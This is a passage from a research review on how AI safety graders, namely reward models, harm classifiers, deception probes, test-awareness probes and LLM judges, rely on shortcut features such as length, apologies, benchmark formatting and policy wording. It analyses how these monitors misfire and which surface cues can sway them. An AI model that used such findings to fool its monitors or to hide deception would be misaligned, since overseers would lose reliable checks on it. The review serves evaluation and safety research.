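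Reward still correlates with length, even in reward models whose developers trained them to avoid a length bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.27, 0.30 and 0.37 for such models, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 would mean that longer answers always score higher. These correlations don't measure how much of the extra reward the longer answers deserved. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a similar ambiguity in systems that grade answers against a checklist. In one set of checklists, 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should include, and longer answers met more of these criteria. A grader that rewards such answers is following the checklist, even if readers would have preferred something shorter.

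A better test uses pairs of answers in which people preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted one. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects 1,000 such pairs from real votes on chatbot answers, without rewriting any of the text. A reward model that often gets these pairs wrong is giving length or formatting more weight than people did.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) provides evidence that the training pairs can cause the problem. In one experiment, it reduced the weight of pairs whose preferred answer was longer, with larger reductions for larger length gaps, and retrained the reward model. Accuracy rose on the hard pairs in the RM-Bench benchmark, where style favours one answer and quality the other, so length had misled the original model at least some of the time. This shortcut comes from how the data was constructed, but through an imbalance in people's choices rather than a difference in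 who wrote the answers.

A length preference can leave a reward model's overall accuracy almost unchanged. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), every reward model analysed favoured the longer text in a set of comparisons about utilitarianism. Each extra token raised the log-odds by 0.07 to 0.14, so ten extra tokens multiplied the odds by between two and four. But the models' estimated accuracy for texts of equal length was within 0.03 of their actual accuracy, probably because the preference helped on some pairs about as much as it hurt on others.

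Such cancellation would help little if developers used the reward model to train the chatbot, because the chatbot could learn to write longer answers every time. A reward model with fixed weights would then resemble the frozen discriminator used by Chi and colleagues, whose student ended up writing excessively long answers.

### Classifiers of harmful requests

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag malicious prompts, using one collection of malicious prompts and one of harmless prompts for each probe. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two collections. But when the malicious training prompts came from ForbiddenQuestions, the probes detected between 0% and 7.5% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench, another benchmark.

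On its own, the drop could be due to an ordinary shift in distribution, since the collections may cover different kinds of harm. Or the probes may have learned to separate questions from commands. The harmless training prompts were mostly instructions, so a probe whose harmful training examples were all questions might have classified a harmful command as harmless. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

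Researchers tested whether probes react to phrasing when the harm is gone. GPT-4o rewrote malicious prompts to be harmless while keeping their grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these prompts. GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions to remove the original phrasing. A probe on the model Llama-3.1-8B flagged 79% of the harmless prompts before paraphrasing and 4% after. The content was harmless both times, so the difference must come from the wording. This is strong evidence of a shortcut, although paraphrasing changes many features at once, so the test doesn't identify which one mattered.

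Vocabulary also misled the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". Wang and colleagues found that a simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases was right at least 84% of the time on the original collections, and usually more than 95%. Surface features were therefore enough to do well on the standard test, though this doesn't prove that the probes used the same features.

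Real detectors would usually learn from more varied data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets, containing about 105,000 prompts in total. The prompts included direct requests for harmful information, jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material such as an email that an AI agent reads). Six datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so a probe could label every prompt in those 11 datasets correctly just by recognising which dataset it came from.

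Fomin tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training. He measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation, in which training and test prompts come from the same datasets, and 0.912 when the whole test dataset was left out of training. Across four language models, the AUC fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

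A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time, so the information needed for a shortcut was available. Fomin classified 14 of the 50 most influential features in one version of the probe as shortcuts, because their weights fell by at least half or reversed when he left out one of the datasets. Removing all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features compensated, so he does not claim that shortcuts cause the drop. The drop also occurred on datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts, where recognising the dataset does not reveal the label. Shortcuts and ordinary shift may both contribute.

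Varied training data also seem to help. Wang and colleagues' probes for Llama-3.1-8B detected at most 42% of AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. Fomin's probe for the same model, trained on many more datasets, detected 91% of AdvBench without having seen any of it. But it detected only 43% of HarmBench, so a probe that does well on one new dataset may do poorly on another.

David and Fomin (2026) later reported stronger transfer in *Prompted to Discriminate*. Probes trained on some sources of malicious prompts and tested on another had an AUC of 0.93 for a Llama model and 0.96 for a Qwen model. The AUC for a Gemma model was only 0.74, but it rose to 0.93 when they added an instruction to classify the input and read the activations after the instruction. The instruction worked about as well when its labels were "A" and "B" instead of "malicious" and "benign", so the improvement did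 not depend on naming the harm. David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself.

Leaving out one dataset also cannot expose a feature common to all the malicious datasets. If researchers wrote most of the malicious prompts for benchmarks and ordinary users wrote most of the harmless ones, a probe could learn the style of benchmark prompts and do well on every new benchmark. It might then miss an attack written by an ordinary user. The same weakness made image detectors look better on Wukong than they should have.

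Classifiers that read text directly can also fail for other reasons. Fomin tested two models that developers had fine-tuned to detect prompt injection. One detected 99.8% of malicious prompts but also flagged 82.4% of harmless ones. The other flagged only 4.2% of harmless prompts but missed every direct request for harmful information. A direct request contains no hidden instruction, so "not an injection" is arguably the correct label. However, the same model also missed 92% of indirect prompt injections, which a mismatch between labels can't explain.

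How developers balance training data can also cause errors, even when the examples do not differ in origin. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) fine-tuned a language model to grade the psychological safety of chatbot replies on six scales. Failing replies were rare, so Keeman and Keeman included each one three times. Most failures involved unsafe advice or poor personal boundaries, and the repetition raised the share of training examples with a boundary failure from 17% to 36%. The grader then gave low scores on these two scales too often. Keeman and Keeman partly corrected this by repeating only the rarer kinds of failure.

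The final grader detected 92% of the replies that the reference scores marked as involving a crisis. The test replies were new to it, but they came from the same 20 scenarios and three chatbots as the training replies. A grader that had learned patterns specific to those chatbots' replies could therefore do well on this test.

### Probes for deception

A deception probe should detect when a model contradicts what it internally represents as true. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) trained several kinds of probe on labelled honest and deceptive answers, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. In one, a model had to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it was human. In another, it falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous.

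The probes' average AUCs ranged from 0.41 to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, but results varied widely between tests. A standard linear probe reached 0.84 on the first test and 0.13 on the second, where it ranked honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones about 87% of the time. So its scores did separate honest from deceptive answers in the second test, but in the wrong direction. The probe may have associated deception with going along with a harmful request, which would make an honest "yes, I know how" look more deceptive than a false denial.

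For comparison, Moustafa and colleagues trained separate probes on half of each test set and tested them on the other half, where they averaged 0.93. A probe could do well on the second test just by detecting denials, because a model's answer there counts as a lie only if it denies knowledge. The average therefore doesn't establish that the activations contain a clear signal of deception that the first probes missed. The four tests also define lying in different ways. Ordinary distribution shift and ambiguous labels therefore seem at least as likely to explain the first probes' lower scores as a shortcut from data construction.

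Moustafa and colleagues cite Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), who reported near-perfect results for a probe that reads the activations after the model answers a follow-up question about whether it was deceptive. In the new tests, a probe of this kind averaged only 0.41. The earlier result may be correct for the deception it covered, but it did not generalize to these lies.

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate deceptive from honest arguments written by language models about factual questions. Accuracy was no better than chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70% to 80% for models above 7 billion, and over 90% for versions trained to reason. A crude cue such as length would probably show up in the small models' activations too, so the failure on those models is evidence against such a cue, unless only the larger models' arguments contained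 it. Boxo and colleagues could also remove the direction a probe used and find another that worked, up to nearly 100 times in some models. They interpret these directions as encoding deception, but some could encode differences in how the models write the two kinds of argument.

*AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes on AI agents that use tools. It replayed records of a Gemini agent's actions through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read that model's activations. A probe for falsification reached an AUC of 0.979. Because the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe could detect only signs of falsification in the transcript, not in Gemini's internal state. Despite the high AUC, the probe missed many deceptive records when few false alarms were allowed. It caught 56.8% of them with the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% with a limit of 1%.

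### Probes for test awareness

To detect whether a model is being tested, researchers often train a probe on benchmark questions and real user requests. The two differ in purpose, but they also look different because benchmark questions usually have a fixed format.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) used four sets of prompts to separate format from purpose. The two standard sets were benchmark questions and user requests of similar length. For the third set, another language model rewrote user requests in benchmark formats, for example by adding four answer options. The fourth set contained the opening lines of dialogues from a benchmark, which look like ordinary conversation. Devbunova trained one probe on only the two standard sets and another on all four. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe labelled as a test.

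| Prompts | Intended label | Trained on two sets | Trained on four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Benchmark dialogue openings | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe had clearly learned the format. When Devbunova had the user requests rewritten in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure, the probe labelled almost none of them as tests. Among the probes described here, this is the clearest example of a shortcut that came from how the data was constructed.

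Devbunova's test does not establish her conclusion that the second probe learned the underlying purpose. The test prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts, so the probe could have learned to recognise the style of the benchmark dialogues and of the model that rewrote the requests. When she tried prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which are also benchmarks, the second probe labelled none of them as tests. The label itself is also unclear, because the only reason to call a line of everyday conversation a test is that a researcher put it in a benchmark.

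*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds a probe from 16 matched pairs of prompts. Each pair presents the same task once as a request for help and once as part of a test, with style, length and topic kept the same. The probe's test data come from separate datasets. These steps remove the most obvious shortcuts, but the wording that announces the test may still matter.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much a probe's results depend on the wording of the prompts used to build it. He wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use, kept the task text identical, and built a probe from each of the 36 combinations. For one family of four models, he calculated the correlation between model size and the probe's ability to separate tests from ordinary use. With one of the test wordings, changing only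 the ordinary-use wording moved this correlation from −0.82 to +0.94. A researcher could therefore conclude that larger models are either more or less aware of tests, depending on the wording.

Noël also examined the 400 prompts that several groups had used to score such probes. A classifier that only counted words separated the tests from the other prompts with an AUC of 0.993. The tests were artificial multiple-choice questions and the other prompts were real user requests, so words such as "choices" identified the tests.

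To find out how well a probe with no information about testing would score, he took one group's published prompt pairs and randomly swapped which prompt in each pair counted as the test. The resulting probes still reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. One reason is that the scoring method takes the best result from any layer and ignores its sign, which gives even a random probe many chances to score well. The published scores are therefore weak evidence of test awareness, though these results don't show that models lack it.

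Devbunova's experiment also comes closest to isolating a constant feature, because nearly all the test prompts in standard training had a benchmark format and the ordinary prompts did not. None of these studies gave every harmful or deceptive training example one known, irrelevant feature and then measured how removing it affected a grader of harm or deception. It is therefore unknown how much of those graders' error comes from constant features.

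## Are language models prompted as safety judges swayed by irrelevant features?

Irrelevant features sway many of these judges, but the size of the effect varies widely between judges and between features. In one experiment, an apology at the start of a harmful answer made most judges more likely to rate it as the safer one, while extra length made little difference. Judges can also make similar-looking errors for other reasons, such as failing to follow part of their instructions, applying a vague criterion in an unintended way, or rarely using one of the available labels.

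Unlike a discriminator, a prompted judge does not learn from the evaluation's examples, so its errors come from its earlier training or the wording of its instructions.

Chatbots often apologise when they refuse a harmful request, so a language model could learn from ordinary training text that apologetic answers tend to be harmless. An apology would then be a shortcut feature. But a judge's sensitivity to apologies does not prove leakage from an expert set, because the judge was never trained on one.

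### Apologies, sources and answer order

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges from the Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral families. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to current judges. The judges were shown pairs of chatbot answers to prompts about misinformation, toxicity, self-harm, sexual content and child sexual abuse, and picked the safer answer or a tie. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant altered the answers or their presentation in five ways.

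- **Apology:** they added an opening sentence in which the chatbot apologised and said it could not respond, but left the rest of the answer in place.
- **Authority:** they added a fake source.
- **Halo:** they added a closing offer to help with something else.
- **Verbosity:** they had a language model rewrite the answer at greater length without changing its meaning.
- **Position:** they swapped the order of the two answers.

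They measured the effects in two ways. In the tie test, each judge compared an answer with an altered copy, so the correct verdict was always a tie. The score is the percentage of comparisons the altered copy won minus the percentage it lost. In the win-rate test, the two answers came from different chatbots, and the score is the change in one chatbot's win rate when all its answers were altered. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the 11 judges. For position, a positive score means the judge favoured the first answer.

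| Alteration | Tie test | Win-rate test |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | −49 to +97 | −8 to +15 |
| Authority | −48 to +2 | −8 to 0 |
| Halo | −17 to +10 | −1 to +2 |
| Verbosity | −25 to +8 | −2 to 0 |
| Position | −36 to +64 | −29 to +18 |

GPT-4 Turbo had the highest apology score in both tests, at 97 and 15. The gap is unsurprising, because even a slight preference for apologies can decide every comparison when the answers are otherwise identical. When the answers come from different chatbots, differences in safety usually outweigh that preference. The win-rate test therefore better indicates how much an apology would distort an evaluation.

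Position had the largest effect in the win-rate test, but researchers can easily correct for it by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results, as Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did when they tested the other alterations. This method can't correct for an apology, because the apology is part of the answer in either order.

Nearly all the judges that reacted to a fake source marked the answer down. This may be justified, since a made-up citation can make misinformation more convincing. A feature's relevance to safety sometimes depends on the answer that contains it.

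Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried three panels of judges that decided by majority vote. The best one combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, partly because the last two had opposite position biases of similar size. It was much less sensitive than the individual judges, but apologies and position still affected it. They chose its members using results from the same tests, so it would probably do worse on new data. A vote can cancel opposite biases, but nine of the 11 judges favoured apologies in the tie test, so most panels would share that bias.

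More recent judges have similar weaknesses. *Style Over Substance* (2026) reports that adding one sentence that didn't affect the content changed between 8% and 20% of particular judges' verdicts. Such changes did not affect one guard model, a model used to filter unsafe text, but a single sentence changed 12% of another's verdicts. Judges can therefore be robust to style, but each one has to be tested.

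### Comparing two equally safe chatbots

Suppose two chatbots are equally safe, and an unbiased judge would prefer each half the time. One always opens with an apology and the other never does. If the shifts that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant measured applied here, GPT-4 Turbo would give the apologetic chatbot a win rate of about 65%. Command R, which was biased against apologies, would give it about 42%, so the choice of judge would decide which chatbot looked safer.

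A larger sample would not remove this bias. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of the 65% is about 1.5 percentage points, so the result would look conclusive. But the standard error reflects only random variation in the choice of prompts, not a bias that affects every comparison in the same direction. The bias would be smaller if the chatbots apologised at more similar rates. If one apologised in 60% of its answers and the other in 20%, the shift with GPT-4 Turbo would be roughly 6 points, assuming it is proportional to the difference in rates.

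Judges that grade one answer at a time can also make equally harmful chatbots appear to differ in safety. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that a change in style could raise a judge's false negative rate, the share of harmful answers it labels safe, by up to 0.24. If 10% of each of two chatbots' answers were harmful, and the judge missed 5% of the first chatbot's harmful answers and 29% of the second's, the measured rates of harm would be 9.5% and 7.1%. The second chatbot would appear to be a quarter less harmful than the first.

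*Style Over Substance* adds that these errors won't cancel out across papers that use different judges, because each judge has different weaknesses. It recommends that researchers report how much a safety score changes when they restyle the answers.

### Saying the same policy in different words

The instructions can also sway a judge. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave judges a written safety policy and records of AI agents' actions, and asked whether each agent's behaviour was safe. They changed the policy but kept the records the same. They argue that a reliable judge should meet three principles.

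1. Its verdicts stay the same when the policy has the same meaning in different words.
2. Its verdicts change in the expected direction when the policy becomes stricter or more lenient.
3. Any remaining instability occurs mainly in cases that people also find ambiguous.

For the first principle, a language model reworded the policy by restructuring sentences, replacing expressions with equivalents (such as "must not" with "is prohibited from"), or moving the exceptions into a separate section at the front. Three annotators then checked each rewording for changes in how binding the rules were, what they covered, their exceptions, the burden of proof, the default verdict and the threshold for a violation. Weng and colleagues replaced any rewording that the annotators did not all accept.

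A judge can also change its verdict when it receives the same prompt twice. Weng and colleagues ran each original prompt three times to measure how often this happens, then subtracted that rate from the rate at which verdicts flipped after a rewording. The three middle columns of the table give the difference. The last column gives all flips, with nothing subtracted, after they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one.

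| Judge | Same prompt again | Sentences restructured | Equivalent expressions | Exceptions moved | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

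Three of the four smaller judges clearly reacted to changes that should not matter. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only large model in the test, showed no excess flips. Nearly all the verdicts that flipped when the lenient policy replaced the strict one went from "unsafe" to "safe", so the judges did take the policy's content into account.

For every judge Weng and colleagues tested, the lenient policy changed at least three times as many verdicts as any equivalent rewording, even without subtracting the flips that occur when the same prompt is repeated. These results don't support their conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength and cannot tell them apart.

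Their results for the third principle are also hard to interpret. They call a flip unreasonable if it occurs in a clear case after a rewording that preserves the meaning. They report that such flips made up 18% to 43% of the total. But half the cases in their main sample were clear, and three of the five kinds of rewording preserved the meaning, while the other two deliberately altered it slightly. About 30% of randomly scattered flips would therefore count as unreasonable. GPT-5.6 Sol's figure was 31%, so its flips may be just noise, but DeepSeek's 43% is harder to explain this way.

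Irrelevant details in the policy also affected verdicts. Adding version numbers and notes about a review committee changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of them. Some of these changes were probably noise, but noise alone would not explain why most went from "safe" to "unsafe". Weng and colleagues suggest that the details made the policy seem stricter.

A judge's robustness to one policy may not carry over to another. GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest average excess of the four smaller judges with the original policy, but the largest with a second policy.

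### Ignoring information that matters

A judge that called every answer safe would pass all of these tests for irrelevant features but would be useless, because nothing could change its verdict. Researchers therefore need to test both whether a judge ignores irrelevant features and whether it responds to relevant ones, especially since improving one can worsen the other. For example, training a judge to disregard the wording of its instructions might also lead it to disregard a real change in the policy.

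In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 judges, three of them specialised for safety, use relevant information. They first had the judges classify 194 English prompts containing slang or references to events from after July 2024, around when many of the models' training data ended. Explaining the unfamiliar term raised the judges' F1 scores by an average of 0.06. F1 combines how many unsafe prompts a judge catches with how often its warnings are right. Explanations that belonged to other prompts rightly made almost no difference.

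The judges were much worse at following a new definition of safety. Under one new definition, all mentions of self-harm were safe and all mentions of sexual content were unsafe. Under another, any mention of a sensitive topic was unsafe, even a request for support services. To follow these definitions, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts on prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, but they changed only about 5%. Measured against the standard definition, they were about as accurate when given no definition as when given the standard one.

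The judges can probably follow instructions in general, since most of them classified texts about sport almost perfectly when Alloula and colleagues declared that only ball sports were unsafe. The judges also followed the altered safety definitions more closely when the instructions left out the word "safety" and asked them to sort prompts into "category 1" and "category 2", which more than doubled the number of changed verdicts. Alloula and colleagues conclude that earlier training gives judges a fixed idea of safety, which the word itself seems to trigger.

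More changes did not always make the verdicts more accurate. The neutral labels raised balanced accuracy on the multilingual prompts from 57.5% to 68.1% under the definition that reversed the rules on self-harm and sexual content. Guessing would score 50%. But they lowered it from 68.4% to 49.4% when the judges graded chatbots' answers under the stricter definition.

The judges that Weng and colleagues tested were far more likely to follow a changed policy than those that Alloula and colleagues tested. One possible reason is that Weng and colleagues deliberately included many ambiguous cases, where a judge's default verdict is easier to change. Another is that they only made an ordinary policy more lenient, whereas Alloula and colleagues reversed rules that developers commonly train into their models.

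The two groups' results on wording also seem to conflict, but they could both be right. Alloula and colleagues tried three rewordings of their instructions and found that most judges' accuracy hardly changed. Weng and colleagues counted the individual verdicts that flipped, and verdicts can flip without changing accuracy if a rewording corrects as many as it spoils.

### Disagreement over unclear criteria

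Two judges may disagree because their instructions don't define what counts as safe and the people who wrote them haven't decided. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six judges to grade GPT-4o-mini's answers on six yes-or-no questions, including whether the answer was safe, whether it refused the request and whether it gave enough warnings. Some answers concerned regulated matters such as finance or decisions about hiring and visas, and others responded to requests involving violence, crime or similar harms.

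They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters when nearly all the verdicts are the same. If two judges each call 95% of answers safe, choosing which ones at random, they will still agree about 90% of the time.

For the English answers about violence and crime, alpha was 0.60 on safety and 0.90 on refusal. For advice in regulated fields, alpha was −0.04 on safety, although the judges' verdicts matched 74% of the time. This was partly due to Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of this advice unsafe, saying that a language model should not give it, while the other judges were more permissive. If that explanation is the real reason for Haiku's verdicts, this looks like a disagreement about policy rather than a shortcut. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels, so they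 couldn't determine from their results which judges were right.

They also found signs of sensitivity to irrelevant features. Gemini 2.5 Flash called one answer safe in English but its Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked warnings, although the English version lacked them too. Their paraphrases are weaker evidence because some made an answer sound more confident or more cautious, and overconfident financial advice could reasonably count as less safe.

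If graders disagree because a criterion is unclear, clarifying it should increase their agreement. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) describes some chatbots that, when asked how to steal card data, explained how to protect it. Graders disagreed about whether these answers were refusals or evasions. After Bin Safi ruled that they were evasions, agreement among three graders on the contested answers rose from 49% to 74%. The ruling also raised the share of answers counted as non-refusals by 8.9 percentage points, although the answers had not changed.

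### Missing labels and labels that graders don't use

Bin Safi gave eight graders the same 900 answers from the chatbot Gemma 3 12B to harmful requests, and had them label each answer as a refusal, evasive, compliant or gibberish. She compared the graders with a reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which labelled 128 of the answers compliant.

The small model Llama 3.1 8B labelled none of them compliant. It labelled 96 of the 128 "evasive" and 32 "refusal", so anyone relying on it would have concluded that the chatbot never complied. It still agreed with the reference judge on 78.0% of all the answers, but a grader that always chose "refusal" would have agreed on 71.6%.

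The graders may have been taking a shortcut, since the label was available in this case. The instructions described evasive answers as ones that turn to fiction or general educational material without giving harmful detail. Llama 3.1 8B and another small grader labelled none of the harmful answers written as fiction compliant, apparently because they responded to the fictional form and overlooked the harmful detail. Bin Safi did not test instructions without the "evasive" label, so it is unclear how much that label's description contributed.

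Size alone does not explain the failure either. gpt-oss-20b found slightly more compliant answers than the larger gpt-oss-120b. Both models reason before giving a verdict, and Bin Safi suggests that the failing graders may have done worse because they had to answer with a single word.

About 100 other answers responded to a garbled reading of the request, and the graders counted anywhere from 49 to 100 of these as something other than a refusal. Bin Safi attributes the spread to the instructions, which had no suitable label for such answers. Adding one would fix this problem, but an extra label wouldn't have helped a grader that ignored "compliant" when it was already available.

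### How far agreement with people can be trusted

Prompted judges can still reasonably do routine grading of material similar to standard benchmarks. Alloula and colleagues cite several studies in which strong models agreed with people on those benchmarks about as often as people agreed with one another, or more often.

Agreement was lower in the harder tests described here, and it varied by subject. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that their judges agreed with the majority of human annotators on 62% to 71% of pairs overall. The best judge reached 78% on child sexual abuse material, but no judge reached 60% on self-harm. A judge may therefore be good enough to evaluate one category but not another.

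Judges can also be more reliable in aggregate than on single answers. When Bin Safi repeated the grading of one set, her reference judge labeled 12.1% of the answers inconsistently, but the overall share of compliant answers stayed between 16.6% and 17.0%. Aggregation cancels random errors but not consistent ones. From a small sample graded by people, Bin Safi estimated compliance at 27.1% for the same set, so the judge's stable figure was probably too low.

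High agreement with people does not rule out a shortcut. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that if 80% of the safe answers in a human-labelled dataset contain an apology, a judge could agree with the labels by detecting apologies. In their tests, GPT-4o Mini agreed with people on 69% of pairs, but an apology moved its win rates by 12 points. Command R Plus's win rates moved by only 1 point, although its 62% agreement with people was tied for the lowest. A human-labelled test set needs harmful answers that apologise and harmless answers that don't to distinguish judging safety from detecting apologies.

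## How can one find out which features a grader relies on?

The most convincing test is to change only one feature of an example and see whether the grader's score changes. But someone has to suspect that feature first, and changing it without changing anything else is harder than it sounds. Tests that take less work can show that there is a problem without identifying the feature responsible.

### Examples from a new source

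The easiest test is to run the grader on labelled examples from a source not used in its training. As the image detectors and the probes for harmful requests showed, accuracy can drop for reasons other than a shortcut, and it can stay high when the grader relies on a shortcut present in both sources.

The test is more informative when researchers choose the new examples so that a particular shortcut fails on them. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports such a test for classifiers trained on the MNLI dataset to decide whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In MNLI, the first sentence is more likely to imply the second when the two share most of their words, so a classifier can do well by looking for shared words. That rule fails on a pair like "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge", where the words are the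 same but the first sentence doesn't imply the second.

A test set called HANS is full of such pairs. A classifier based on the language model BERT scored about 84% on new MNLI pairs but only 52% on HANS, where guessing would score 50%. One based on RoBERTa, which had stronger pretraining, scored 74% on HANS. Unlike an ordinary new dataset, HANS targets word overlap, so these results point to that specific shortcut.

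### Inputs without the target property

Another approach is to remove whatever the grader should be judging and check whether the rest still predicts the label. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. A researcher could delete the words and train a new classifier on only the layout and length. If it labels 75% of held-out answers correctly, when guessing would get 50%, then features other than the content help predict the label. TRAIL's constraining sets use the same idea, since a discriminator that can tell apart frames showing no skill must be using something else.

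*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) applies this test to its own benchmark, which checks whether reward models prefer answers that suit a particular user. Two classifiers given only stylistic features never exceeded 65% accuracy. The paper presents this as evidence against stylistic shortcuts, but 65% is well above chance for a choice between two labels, so the result is more useful as a baseline. A reward model that scores 65% on this benchmark may have learned only style, while one that scores 85% must be using something the two classifiers missed.

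Such a classifier reveals a leak in the data, but the grader under test may not use it. To find out, researchers can run the grader itself on the reduced inputs. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) did this with reward models that score solutions to mathematics problems. Deleting the question changed the scores relatively little, while reducing each solution to its final answer changed them most.

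This may not mean that the reward model ignores the question, because a full solution often repeats enough of the problem for a reader to work out what was asked. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found that including the user's request didn't improve their predictions of which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. They suggest a similar explanation, that the answers may already have implied the request. Pairing each solution with the wrong question would be a harder test, since the solution would no longer be correct but a reward model that ignores the question would still give it a high score.

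A dataset may still contain shortcuts when a classifier that sees only part of each input scores at chance, because a shortcut can depend on the part the researcher removed. For example, a classifier that reads only the second sentence of each MNLI pair cannot detect word overlap between the two sentences.

### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair avoids these problems by keeping the whole input and changing one feature. If the change doesn't affect the target property, both versions should get the same score, apart from the random variation seen when a prompted judge grades the same text twice. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ran this kind of test by adding apologies to chatbot answers.

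Ravuru and Srivastava automated the process for MNLI. For each suspected pattern, such as a negation in the second sentence, they did the following.

1. GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences.
2. A short program confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a language model from a different family checked that the relation was still the same. If an edit failed, GPT-4o tried again with feedback.
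3. They ran the classifier on both versions and measured how far its probability for the suspected label fell. A pattern counted as one the classifier used if the average fall was statistically significant and larger than a small threshold of about 3 percentage points.

Of ten patterns that were statistically associated with a label, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six, although both had learned from the same data. Neither used a pattern with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, even though that pattern multiplied the odds of its label by ten. We therefore cannot use statistics about a dataset to determine what a particular grader learned from it.

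The same thing happened with film reviews. Thirteen patterns in two collections of reviews predicted whether a review was positive, but removing them while preserving the sentiment had no significant effect on a BERT classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because the patterns were mostly sentiment words, which express what the classifier should detect. They ran this check only once, with one type of model.

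Edits can also cause false alarms by changing the target property. In an audit of 100 edits that had passed the automatic checks, 94 preserved the correct label. If the classifier had correctly lowered its probability from 1 to 0 on the other six, those six alone would have reduced the average by 6 percentage points, twice the threshold. An effect of 4 points could therefore come entirely from bad edits, but an effect of 30 points could not.

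The problem may be worse for a safety grader. Removing a warning from an answer about medication shortens the answer but may also make it more dangerous, so a grader that then lowers its score isn't necessarily biased towards length. Ravuru and Srivastava also acknowledge that their edits can't hold everything else fixed. When an example contained several patterns, GPT-4o usually removed them together, so the measured fall is an upper limit on what any one of them contributed.

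A broad paraphrase is easier to produce than a targeted edit, but it tests less. When *Personalized RewardBench* had a language model reword every answer, the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, within the margin of error of about 3 points. The models evidently don't depend much on exact wording, but they could still depend on length or amount of detail, which a paraphrase may barely change.

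### Accuracy in each combination of label and feature

To measure how much a shortcut feature inflates a grader's accuracy, researchers need four kinds of labelled examples: unsafe with the feature, unsafe without it, safe with it and safe without it. Editing one example at a time doesn't show the size of this effect. Suppose the feature is a marker phrase that appears in some answers, and a safety grader flags the following shares of answers.

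| Answers | With the phrase | Without the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 96% | 40% |
| Safe | 60% | 4% |

Now suppose the phrase appears in 90% of the unsafe answers and 10% of the safe answers in the usual test set. The grader flags 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 40% = 90.4% of the unsafe answers, and 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 4% = 9.6% of the safe ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on unsafe and safe answers, is 90.4%.

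If the phrase is equally common in both classes, balanced accuracy falls to 68%, regardless of how often the phrase appears. If it appears in 10% of the unsafe answers and 90% of the safe ones, balanced accuracy is 45.6%, which is worse than guessing. All three results come from the same grader on different test sets.

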